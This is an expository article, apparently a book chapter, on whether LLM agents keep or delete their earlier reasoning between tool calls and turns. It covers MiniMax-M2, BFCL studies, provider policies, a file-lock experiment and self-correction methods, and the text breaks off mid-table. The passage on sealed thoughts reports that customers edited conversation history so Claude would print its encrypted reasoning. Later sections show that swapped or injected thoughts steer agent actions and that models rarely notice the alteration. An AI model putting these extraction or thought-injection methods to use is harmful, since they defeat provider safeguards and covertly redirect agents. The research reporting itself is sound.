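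In December 2025, Anthropic updated its post with a note recommending ordinary thinking over the tool in most cases. By then its newer models could think between tool calls without a special tool.

### Thought, action, observation

With interleaved thinking, an agent repeats three steps: a thought, an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (the tool's result). In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, Claude thinks once, calls a calculator, queries a database and answers. With interleaving, it also thinks after the calculator returns $7,500, and again after the database returns the $5,200 average, when it works out that $7,500 is 44% higher. Both versions give the same answer, but the additional thoughts would matter more if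 a result were surprising, for example if the database returned an error.

Interleaving determines when the model thinks, and retention determines what it can read later. Suppose $u$ is the user's request, and $c_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ are the thought, action and observation at step $i$. Before its third thought, the model reads one of these histories:

$$\text{kept: } u,\ c_1, a_1, o_1,\ c_2, a_2, o_2 \qquad\qquad \text{deleted: } u,\ a_1, o_1,\ a_2, o_2$$

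When earlier thoughts are deleted, the model can still read its past actions and what the tools returned, but not its reasons for those actions.

Developers can delete thoughts between tool calls or only between turns. A turn is everything from one user message up to the next, and it may contain many tool calls. The following table shows an invented example of deletion between turns, in which an agent helps a user plan a trip. In the third turn, the user asks to fly in the morning instead.

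| | What the model reads in the third turn, thoughts kept | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | Request for a flight under $300; search results with a morning and an evening flight at $280; thought: "the morning flight leaves 40 minutes to change planes, too tight"; offer of the evening flight | Request; search results; offer of the evening flight |
| Second turn | Request for a hotel; thought: "the flight lands at 23:10, so the desk must be open late"; booking at a hotel with a night desk | Request; booking |
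| Third turn | Request to fly in the morning instead | The same request |

If the model still has its earlier thoughts, it can immediately warn the user about the connection. Otherwise, it must notice the problem again from the same flight times, and it might book the flight without doing so.

### MiniMax-M2 with and without its thoughts

The Chinese company MiniMax released M2, a model for agents, in October 2025. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion for each token. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains why the developers came to rely on interleaved thinking. Early versions performed inconsistently as agents, and the team concluded that thinking once at the start was not enough. On long tasks, the model lost track of its instructions, and tools kept returning results it could not have planned for.

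The article also tells users to keep every thought in the history, because for M2 "its context is its memory". A few days later, MiniMax (2025) explained that OpenAI's Chat Completions, the most widely used programming interface for language models, had no way to send thoughts back to the model. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications left the thoughts out anyway. Many users were therefore running M2 with its thoughts deleted, often without knowing it, and reporting that it performed worse than advertised.

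To show the cost, MiniMax published scores for both conditions.

| MiniMax-M2 | Task | Thoughts kept | Thoughts deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service, a successor to τ-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Hard web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant with tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
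| xBench | Search tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

All five differences favour keeping the thoughts, but some are more convincing than others. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a gap of 2.2 points is 11 problems, which could easily be due to chance. If MiniMax used the 103-question version of GAIA from its technical report, the gap there is eight questions. The gaps on Tau² and BrowseComp are much harder to explain by chance.

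MiniMax doesn't specify which thoughts it removed, but it probably deleted those between tool calls in the middle of a task, which is more than most providers delete. In SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp and GAIA, the agent gets one request and then works without further user messages, so removing only the thoughts from before the latest user message would have removed nothing.

These scores also do not measure how much an agent gains from keeping its earlier thoughts. MiniMax built M2 to work with those thoughts in context. Deleting them leaves a history unlike those M2 was trained on, in which it seems to have acted repeatedly without thinking. Some of the loss may come from this unfamiliar history rather than from the missing information. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of M2 with its thoughts always deleted and evaluate each copy under the conditions it was trained for. If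 the second copy scored 80 on Tau², for example, retention would add 7 points there instead of 23.

### Smaller effects in independent tests

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. Keeping earlier thoughts improved scores by about 2 to 5%.

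In the same study, other factors could also produce a difference of this size. Scores varied by up to about 3% between runs that differed only in their random seed, because one early deviation can change the rest of a conversation. The researchers therefore averaged over three runs. Scores fell by 6 to 8% when they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message instead of using the model's normal format, although the information was the same. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt also raised the multi-turn scores substantially. A five-point difference between two published agents may therefore come from how they handle the history rather than from the model.

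### One deletion, eight models

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, studied deletion on a larger scale. Their concern was services that pass a user's conversation from one provider to another. The new provider usually can't use the old one's thoughts, so the service strips them out. The researchers ran eight open models on multi-turn BFCL tasks of two to eight turns each. Five models attempted all 794 tasks and three attempted 200, with three random seeds in every condition:

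- **Retention.** The model reads the thoughts from all earlier turns.
- **Cross-turn deletion.** The model reads no thoughts from earlier turns.
- **Mid-session deletion.** The researchers remove the thoughts from the first 40% of turns, rounded down, and keep the later ones. In a five-turn session, the model loses the thoughts from the first two turns.

In every condition, the model keeps its thoughts from the current turn, including those from before the last tool call, so the deletion is milder than the one MiniMax probably used.

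BFCL's checker, which had no information about the condition, decided whether each session succeeded. The main measure is the success rate $S$ with retention minus the rate with cross-turn deletion:

$$\Delta_{\text{del}}(S) = S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{deleted}}$$

A positive value means deletion did harm. The researchers also recorded how many sessions repeated at least one call, meaning the same function with the same inputs. The table gives all rates in percent.

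| Model | Success, kept | Success, cross-turn deletion | Success, mid-session deletion | Effect (points) | Sessions with a repeated call, kept → cross-turn deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 | +51.3 | 18.5 → 26.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | +16.5 | 15.0 → 7.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 | +1.3 | 30.3 → 30.2 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 | −0.1 | 38.5 → 34.7 |
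| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 | −0.2 | 34.3 → 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 → 46.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 | −3.1 | 37.1 → 36.4 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −3.9 | 16.8 → 22.7 |

Deleting earlier thoughts made little or no difference for five of the eight models, but Baichuan-M2-32B went from solving half of its tasks to solving 3 of 573. Its success rate fell by 53.0, 47.2 and 53.8 points across the three seeds. R1-Distill-14B did better without its old thoughts, but it failed nearly every task either way, so its gain is weak evidence about models that can solve them.

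The number of parameters does not predict the effect. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. The smaller of the two GLM models was far more sensitive than the larger one, while Qwen3 was insensitive at all three sizes. How much a model relies on its old thoughts probably depends more on its training, including whether the training conversations contained old thoughts, but eight models are too few to identify the cause.

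The training explanation fits Qwen3 well, because the model normally works without its earlier thoughts. Its developers advise leaving them out of the history, and its standard template, the program that turns a conversation into text for the model, removes them automatically. But the template also raises a doubt about the Qwen3 results, because Li and colleagues used each model's official template for every request. If the template removed the old thoughts in the retention condition too, the two conditions were identical and the effect had to be close to zero. That could explain why Li and colleagues' 95% interval runs from −3.2 to +2.2 points, while Liu and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 5% for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. Differences in prompts or in the version of the benchmark could also explain the discrepancy.

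Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on 200 tasks, deleting 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its earlier thoughts. Its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%, with no trend. The same doubt applies to this test.

### What a repeated call can reveal

An agent that can't read its earlier reasoning might repeat work, which success rates don't show, so Li and colleagues also counted repeated calls. In one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its earlier thoughts, but it took 6 calls to carry out its plan with them and 410 without them. In another, R1-Distill-14B listed the contents of the same folder 418 times after its thoughts were deleted mid-session. Baichuan-M2-32B mostly gave up instead. On a task it had solved in 4 calls, it made one call and stopped.

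The measure needs to be read alongside the success rate. GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself in fewer sessions after deletion, but only because it tended to stop early. The measure also counts a session with one repeated call the same as one with 418. Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 44% of its sessions even with all thoughts kept, and deletion raised that by only 1.7 points, so the session with 410 calls was not typical.

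In the mid-session results, partial deletion surprisingly did more harm than complete deletion to R1-Distill-14B and GLM-Z1-32B. R1-Distill-14B repeated a call in 66.4% of sessions after partial deletion, compared with 22.7% after complete deletion. GLM-Z1-32B solved 23.8% of its tasks after partial deletion and 27.8% after complete deletion. Partial deletion did less harm than complete deletion to Baichuan-M2-32B and GLM-Z1-9B. A history in which only some turns have thoughts may disrupt certain models more than a history without any thoughts. An agent could end up with such a mixed history if it switches providers mid-task.

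Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who plans to delete thoughts should first run the model on 200 tasks in each condition. Even then, the margin of error is almost 10 points in either direction. GLM-Z1-32B seemed to lose 10 points in an earlier test with only 40 tasks, but it lost only 1.3 on the full set. Many informal tests of agents use only a few dozen tasks, so the differences they find can easily mislead.

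### When old thoughts get in the way

In the tasks so far, the agent works on software, databases or web pages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested conversations in which the model has to achieve a goal by talking to a person, played by a second model. It had to reach social goals, comfort someone in distress, persuade someone to donate up to $2, or buy an item cheaply. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash. A bargaining score of 1 means the model paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the midpoint between the buyer's and the seller's targets or reached no agreement.

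| Qwen3.8-Flash | No thinking | Thinking, old thoughts deleted | Thinking, old thoughts kept | Old thoughts kept, conversation run as tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation ($) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bargaining | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Thinking improved all four outcomes. Keeping the old thoughts then improved bargaining further but lowered the other three. The gain in bargaining and the loss in emotional support are clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, while the other two losses are no larger than that variation. Keeping old thoughts therefore seems to have made little difference in ordinary conversation and may have done some harm when the model was comforting people.

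The last column complicates this, because the model again kept all of its thoughts but had the best score on every outcome. Here the model spoke by calling a tool named "interact" and received the other person's reply as the tool's result, so the whole conversation was formatted as one long tool-using task. It also used 35 to 62% fewer thinking tokens per decision than when it kept its thoughts in ordinary conversation. Across the two models tested, buyers in this format made lower opening offers and agreed on lower prices than buyers who thought in ordinary conversation.

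Developers train models heavily on long tool-using tasks, where the model can read its earlier thoughts, so Qwen3.8-Flash may have learned to use old thoughts in that format but not in ordinary chat. But Chen and colleagues did not test the tool format with the old thoughts deleted, so the format alone could explain the whole gain.

Anthropic states in its documentation that keeping thoughts doesn't harm its models' performance. That may be true of Claude, but the emotional support score suggests it isn't true of every model on every task. The file-lock experiment, discussed next, examines one reason thinking again can sometimes work better than keeping earlier thoughts.

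### What the providers keep

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all want the model to keep its earlier thoughts during a turn that uses tools. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if the customer's program does not return the thoughts during function calling. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a similar error. Anthropic requires customers to return the thoughts with the tool's result, and OpenAI strongly recommends it. The companies differ more in what they do with old thoughts after the user sends a new message, and in how much of those thoughts the customer can read.

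| Provider | Thoughts from earlier turns | Form in which the customer receives them | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept by default on GPT-5.6 models, dropped by default on earlier ones | Encrypted, or stored by OpenAI | A summary, on request |
| Anthropic | Kept by default on recent models, dropped on older ones | Encrypted | A summary, which most recent models return only on request |
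| Google | Customers should return them with the conversation | Encrypted | A summary, on request |
| DeepSeek | Kept if the model used tools, ignored otherwise | Plain text | Everything |

The trend is towards keeping more of a model's earlier thoughts. OpenAI followed Anthropic in making this the default with GPT-5.6, and also offers it as an option on GPT-6.1 Sol. In OpenAI's example, a customer asks the model to find the likely bug in a program, then asks it in a new message to fix the bug. If the earlier thoughts are kept, the model can start from its diagnosis. OpenAI's models can read earlier thoughts only from their own family, so GPT-5.6 cannot use those of GPT-5.5.

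If a DeepSeek model answered without tools, the system ignores its old thoughts in later turns. If it used tools, the customer must send those thoughts back in every later turn. In the documentation's example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model first calls a tool to get the date. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model's thought already contains the date, and it goes straight to the weather tool. The date also appears in the earlier tool result, so the model might have skipped the date lookup even without its old thoughts.

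### Sealed thoughts

Encryption lets a model remember thoughts that its user can't read. A customer's program usually stores the conversation and sends all of it with each new request, so the thoughts have to pass through the customer's computer. With Claude, the process works like this:

1. Claude writes a thought, and Anthropic's server encrypts the full text.
2. The server sends the encrypted text to the customer with a summary or an empty field.
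3. The customer's program returns the encrypted text unchanged with the next request.
4. The server decrypts it and puts the original thought back into the text that Claude reads.

Rewriting the readable field has no effect, because the server rebuilds the thought from the encrypted copy. Anthropic also trains or configures some models to refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the reply.

Some customers got around the encryption by editing earlier messages in a conversation so that Claude, which could still read its old thoughts, would print them. According to Anthropic, people who wanted to train other models on Claude's reasoning did this on an industrial scale. Anthropic therefore checks, for its newest models, that nothing before a thought has changed. If something has, the request fails unless the customer agrees to drop the affected thoughts. The check applies to every account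 for Claude Fable 5.2, but only to accounts created since the end of August 2026 for several slightly older models.

The check also catches programs that edit a conversation for harmless reasons, such as shortening old messages to save space. Anthropic warns that dropping thoughts can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, presumably because Claude has to work things out again. On some models, only the account that produced a thought, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason, since a thought may contain private information and someone who shares a transcript can't check what the encrypted parts contain.

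Several Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. In one example, Claude explains that a program never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to edit the file. These updates are notes for the person watching, not the reasoning, and customers receive only a summary of them. When a customer asks for summaries of everything, the updates look the same as summarised reasoning. Google also provides summaries, which its Firebase documentation calls "synthesized versions" of the raw thoughts.

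Full thoughts remain readable mainly in open models, such as those from DeepSeek and MiniMax. They are also readable in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which served as teacher and judge in Meta's experiments. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the thoughts through a series of tool calls until the model gives its final reply. With these models, researchers can delete a single thought, change a sentence in it or replace it with a thought from another task, then observe what the agent does. With Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, outsiders can at most remove whole thoughts, and only where the provider allows it.

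## The file-lock experiment: thinking anew or remembering

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) compared how much open models benefit from thinking again before each action and from keeping their old thoughts. The facts in their task keep changing, so a thought that was correct two steps ago may now be wrong.

### The task

The agent works in a file system with three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

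The first message shows which files are locked. After commands 2, 4 and 6 in each episode, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. A message names the file but not its new state. All messages and commands stay in the prompt in every condition, so the agent can always work out the new state by counting the file's toggles since the first message. It can also use a turn to check a file's lock.

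In one episode, Qwen3-8B acts without thinking. At the start, alpha.log is unlocked and the other three files are locked.

| Turn | Command | Result | What follows from the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to /logs | Done | |
| 2 | List the files | beta.log and gamma.log; the job toggles gamma.log | gamma.log is now unlocked |
| 3 | Check gamma.log | Unlocked | |
| 4 | Move gamma.log | Moved; the job toggles beta.log | beta.log is now unlocked |
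| 5 | Check beta.log | Unlocked | |
| 6 | Move beta.log | Moved; the job toggles beta.log | beta.log is locked again |
| 7 | Check beta.log | Locked | |
| 8 | Finish | | |

The agent succeeds, but all three checks were unnecessary. It could have worked out the first two answers, and the third concerned a file it had already archived. If it had tried to move beta.log on turn 3, it would have broken the rule.

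### Thinking now against keeping old thoughts

Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Each model can think first or answer directly, using the same weights. They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. The violation rate is the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that target a locked file. The table also gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed the task without touching a locked file.

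| Before each command | Kept from the agent's earlier turns | Violations, Qwen3-8B | Violations, Qwen3.5-9B | Success, Qwen3-8B | Success, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | Commands | 22.8 | 15.2 | 44 | 35 |
| Thought | Commands | 1.9 | 4.8 | 76 | 53 |
| Thought | Commands and short replies | 2.3 | 3.7 | 74 | 53 |
| Thought | Commands, replies and thoughts | 1.4 | 3.4 | 76 | 65 |

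For Qwen3-8B, the two effects on the violation rate are

$$\text{generating: } 22.8 - 1.9 = 20.9 \qquad\qquad \text{retaining: } 1.9 - 1.4 = 0.5$$

The half-point gain from retention could easily be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating thoughts accounts for 10.4 points and retaining them for 1.4, but the estimate is less precise, and retention could have up to 44% of the effect of generation. Thinking also lowered the violation rate at every other size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

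Keeping old thoughts raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by almost 13 points, mainly because the model locked report.txt more often. It also shortened Qwen3-8B's new thoughts, from an average of about 8,300 characters per turn to about 3,600. This fits Anthropic's warning that Claude may write many more tokens when its earlier thoughts are removed.

Without thinking, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the file's latest listed state was "locked" and the job had not toggled it since, so the agent tried to move the file even though it didn't need to track any toggles to know it was locked. Thinking therefore helps here largely by getting the agent to apply the rule, rather than by helping it work out the file's state.

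### When old thoughts help

An agent that never thinks has no earlier thoughts to keep in its history, so Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had thought at every turn, and had the model choose the next command without thinking again. Qwen3-8B broke the rule 21 times when its history held only the earlier commands, 6 times when it also held the earlier replies, and 5 times with the full thoughts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the counts were 39, 4 and 5. The short replies worked about as well as the full thoughts because most of them contained a brief note on the agent's reasoning.

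Qwen3.5-9B improved partly because it did less. When the models could read their old thoughts, Qwen3.5-9B's correct moves of log files fell from 40 to 24, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 30 to 42.

Notes about what to do helped most. Qwen3.5-9B committed 26 violations when Mouseli and Moayedi replaced every note with the repeated word "Noted." It committed 24 when they kept only the sentences that gave a file's lock, and 13 when they kept only sentences about actions, such as a plan to check a file. The same comparison was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B.

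Keeping old thoughts also helped in longer episodes, even when the agent thought at every step. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7% and raised its success rate from 67% to 75%. Keeping only the short replies did not reduce violations. Thinking still mattered far more, since the violation rate without it was 28.5%. But sixteen turns is short for an agent, and if the benefit of keeping old thoughts continues to grow with episode length, it could be substantial over hundreds of steps. *Computation, Not Memory* is a fair title for the eight-turn results, but it may not fit long tasks as well.

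A further test suggests that keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the history can help it continue to reason. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B the history as plain text instead of in its usual chat format. When that history showed only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns, even though it was supposed to reason. When the history included its earlier reasoning, this happened on only 13% of turns, and the violation rate fell from 17.7% to 7.6%. Here, keeping the old reasoning helped largely because it led the model to produce new reasoning. MiniMax-M2 may have had a similar problem when MiniMax deleted its earlier reasoning.

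### When a note goes out of date

To test how agents handle outdated notes, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points where the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked and nothing had happened to that file since. They then continued each episode both with and without a message that the job had toggled the file's lock. If the agent had noted "beta.log is unlocked", the toggle locks the file, and moving it becomes a violation.

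The table shows how often the agent moved such a file in 75 cases per model. Moving the file is correct unless the toggle has occurred.

| | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, after toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, after toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thought, commands kept | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No thought, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Thought, commands kept | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
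| Thought, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

When Qwen3-8B had its notes but no current thought, it hardly reacted to the toggle. It moved the file 36 times when that was safe and 31 times when it was not. The notes increased the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31.

Counting unsafe moves alone would favour an agent that rarely moves anything. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore also ran 75 cases in which the note reads "locked" and the toggle unlocks the file, and averaged the change in the right direction over both sets. For Qwen3-8B with notes, this gives

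$$\text{no thought: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{36-31}{75} + \frac{9-3}{75}\right) = 0.07 \qquad \text{thought: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{52-21}{75} + \frac{19-0}{75}\right) = 0.33$$

A score of 1 would mean that the agent always moved the file when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 0.11 to 0.31. Thinking had a similar effect when the agents had no notes, so it made them respond more to new events in general.

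Even with a current thought, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model concluded in its thought that the file was unlocked. In 11 of these thoughts, it wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". It seems to have confused the new event with the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each message with its position, such as "Event after command 4", and told the model that every message reports a separate event. These changes cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The unlabelled version had produced 21 in the first run, so a difference of five between runs means little. The labels did not help the model when it acted without thinking. Qwen3.5-9B avoided most of these mistakes by checking the file, which it did in 36 of 75 cases.

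Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks show the same bias towards old values. Mouseli and Moayedi asked it whether a file was locked and measured how often a locked file got a higher score for "locked" than an unlocked one. Guessing would give 50%. Without thinking, the figure was 99% when the last written value was still correct and 28% when a toggle had made it outdated. Thinking first raised the 28% to 77%.

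Outdated information is easier to resist when the prompt also contains the current value. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran gave Qwen3-8B both an outdated note and the correct value. The model never followed a plain note, but it almost always followed one that looked newer than the correct value. In the file-lock task, the prompt doesn't give the current value after a toggle, so the agent has to work it out or check.

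Larger models can also lose track of the current state, even after thinking. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's replies hit the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the researchers gave them the final state instead of the log. Working out the state anew may be impractical with a history that long. A running record that the agent updates after each event might do better, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

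### Does it matter what the thought contains?

The agent's thoughts could help only by giving it more computation. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put five different things where the current thought would go. The table gives violations out of attempts. These rates are not comparable with those from full episodes because they come from single decisions, taken from the histories of agents that had been thinking.

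| In place of the thought | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the model's own thought has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| A thought from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own thought | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

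The dots made no clear difference, which rules out the idea that any text of the right length would work. But dots allow less sequential computation than a written thought, and these models had no training in using them.

More surprisingly, the agent often moved files that the table of locks listed as locked, even though the table contained everything the agent needed to know. Violations per attempt fell with the table, but Qwen3-8B made so many more attempts that its total violations rose from 21 to 32. It checked a file on only 18 of the 400 prompts with the table, compared with 155 without it.

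Guo and colleagues' models made no errors when given the current state, but they only had to report it. In the file-lock task, the agent must also connect "locked" with "do not move", which the table does not do for it. This fits the 106 violations on files that the history plainly listed as locked.

### Swapping thoughts between histories

The strongest evidence that the content of a thought matters comes from an experiment in which Mouseli and Moayedi swapped a model's thoughts. They made two copies of a history that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had the model think about each copy, then exchanged the two thoughts and let the model choose a command. The table shows how often the model moved the file.

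| File in the agent's history | Thought written for | Qwen3-8B, of 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, of 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked file | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 | 41 |

When given a thought written for the unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved the file almost equally often whether its own history listed the file as locked or unlocked. In most pairs it never moved the file, usually because something else came first, so the test is informative only for the remaining pairs.

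The history still had some influence. For Qwen3-8B, keeping the locked history and replacing the thought raised the log-probability of the move from −29.3 to −13.6. Keeping the thought for the locked file and changing only the history raised it to −21.8, but this shift was rarely enough to change the command.

Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the swap with files whose lock the job had toggled once, so the model had to work out whether the file was currently locked. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B followed the initial lock value, which was out of date. Out of 122 pairs, it moved the file in 17 when the file was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. These counts changed to 4 locked and 37 unlocked when the model used its own thoughts, and to 39 locked and 4 unlocked when it was given swapped thoughts. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved these files after thinking, even when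 they were unlocked.

Mouseli and Moayedi also made a smaller change to the thought, reversing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in explicit statements about the file. The agent's decision about whether to move the file changed in only one pair. One edited thought lists "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The model seems to have followed the plan in its finished thought even when the stated facts no longer supported it.

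The outcome is different when a model still has reasoning to do after the edit. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), Xin had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. Qwen3-8B carried the error through to its answer 94% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so almost always. Without writing out the arrangements, these models did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps. In the file-lock edit, the conclusion was already written, so the changed facts could affect only the command itself.

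Swaps also work on a model from another developer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They combined the prompt for one decision with part of a thought from another. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the borrowed thought, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice often changed its decision. This worked in every case where the model was less than 70% confident in its original action, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% confident.

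Models may accept thoughts they didn't produce partly because they don't recognise that the thoughts aren't their own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), Napa, Singh and colleagues found that four large open models were only modestly better than chance at telling whether someone had altered their reasoning, even when warned.

In these tests, the written thought is a cause of the action, not just a commentary on a decision the model makes from the history alone. But the swap can't show how the model arrived at a thought, because it starts from a finished one. A thought can determine the action and still leave out something that shaped the thought. Hint experiments look for such omissions.

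### Where the result may not hold

Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the task has only four files. The effect of retaining old thoughts differs between models. On the BFCL tool-calling tasks, Li and colleagues found no benefit for Qwen3-8B and Liu and colleagues found a small one, while Baichuan-M2-32B failed almost completely without its old thoughts.

The experiment may also understate the effect of keeping earlier thoughts. The standard templates of both Qwen models remove these thoughts, so Mouseli and Moayedi had to insert them as plain text, a format the models may not have seen in training. MiniMax's test had the opposite bias, because it removed old thoughts from a model built to use them. The file-lock experiment also kept the full record of events in the prompt throughout. An agent whose old tool results had been cut or summarised to save space would depend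 more on its earlier thoughts.

The comparison between thinking and not thinking also does not control for computation. Qwen3-8B wrote thousands of characters before each command with thinking and at most 12 tokens without it. An agent without thoughts could use the same computation to sample many commands and take a vote, or to take extra turns checking locks. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test how much of the 20.9-point difference would remain against such an agent.

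## Checking an answer after writing it: self-correction

The file-lock agent thought before it acted, but a model can also answer first, then check its answer and revise it if it finds a mistake. The model may base this self-correction on its own judgement alone, on an outside signal such as a failed test, or on a lesson it wrote down after an earlier attempt.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine uses only the model's own judgement. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three prompts and no extra training:

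1. Write a draft.
2. Give specific feedback on the draft. When the draft was a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model called the loop slow and recommended the formula n(n+1)/2.
3. Rewrite the draft using the feedback.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, and the earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. On school mathematics, none of the three models tested gained more than 0.2 points. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model its answer was wrong.

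*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) combines outside feedback with stored lessons. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it failed. The evaluator can be an answer key, a set of tests, or a simple rule, such as counting any attempt with more than 30 actions as a failure. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for a fresh attempt. The agent keeps at most three of these accounts.

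In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and succeeded on the next attempt. With up to 12 rounds of learning, the agent solved 130 of 134 such tasks.

Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately, using 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them at the first attempt. It reached 68% when it wrote its own tests and then reflected in writing on the failures. With the tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%, and with reflections but no tests it fell to 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. Each of these gaps is only four problems, so the evidence is weak, but later work has found similar results.

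Self-written tests can also mislead. On a set of Python exercises called MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%.

### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that several reported gains depended on researchers using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without the correct answer, allowing two rounds of correction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

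| | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
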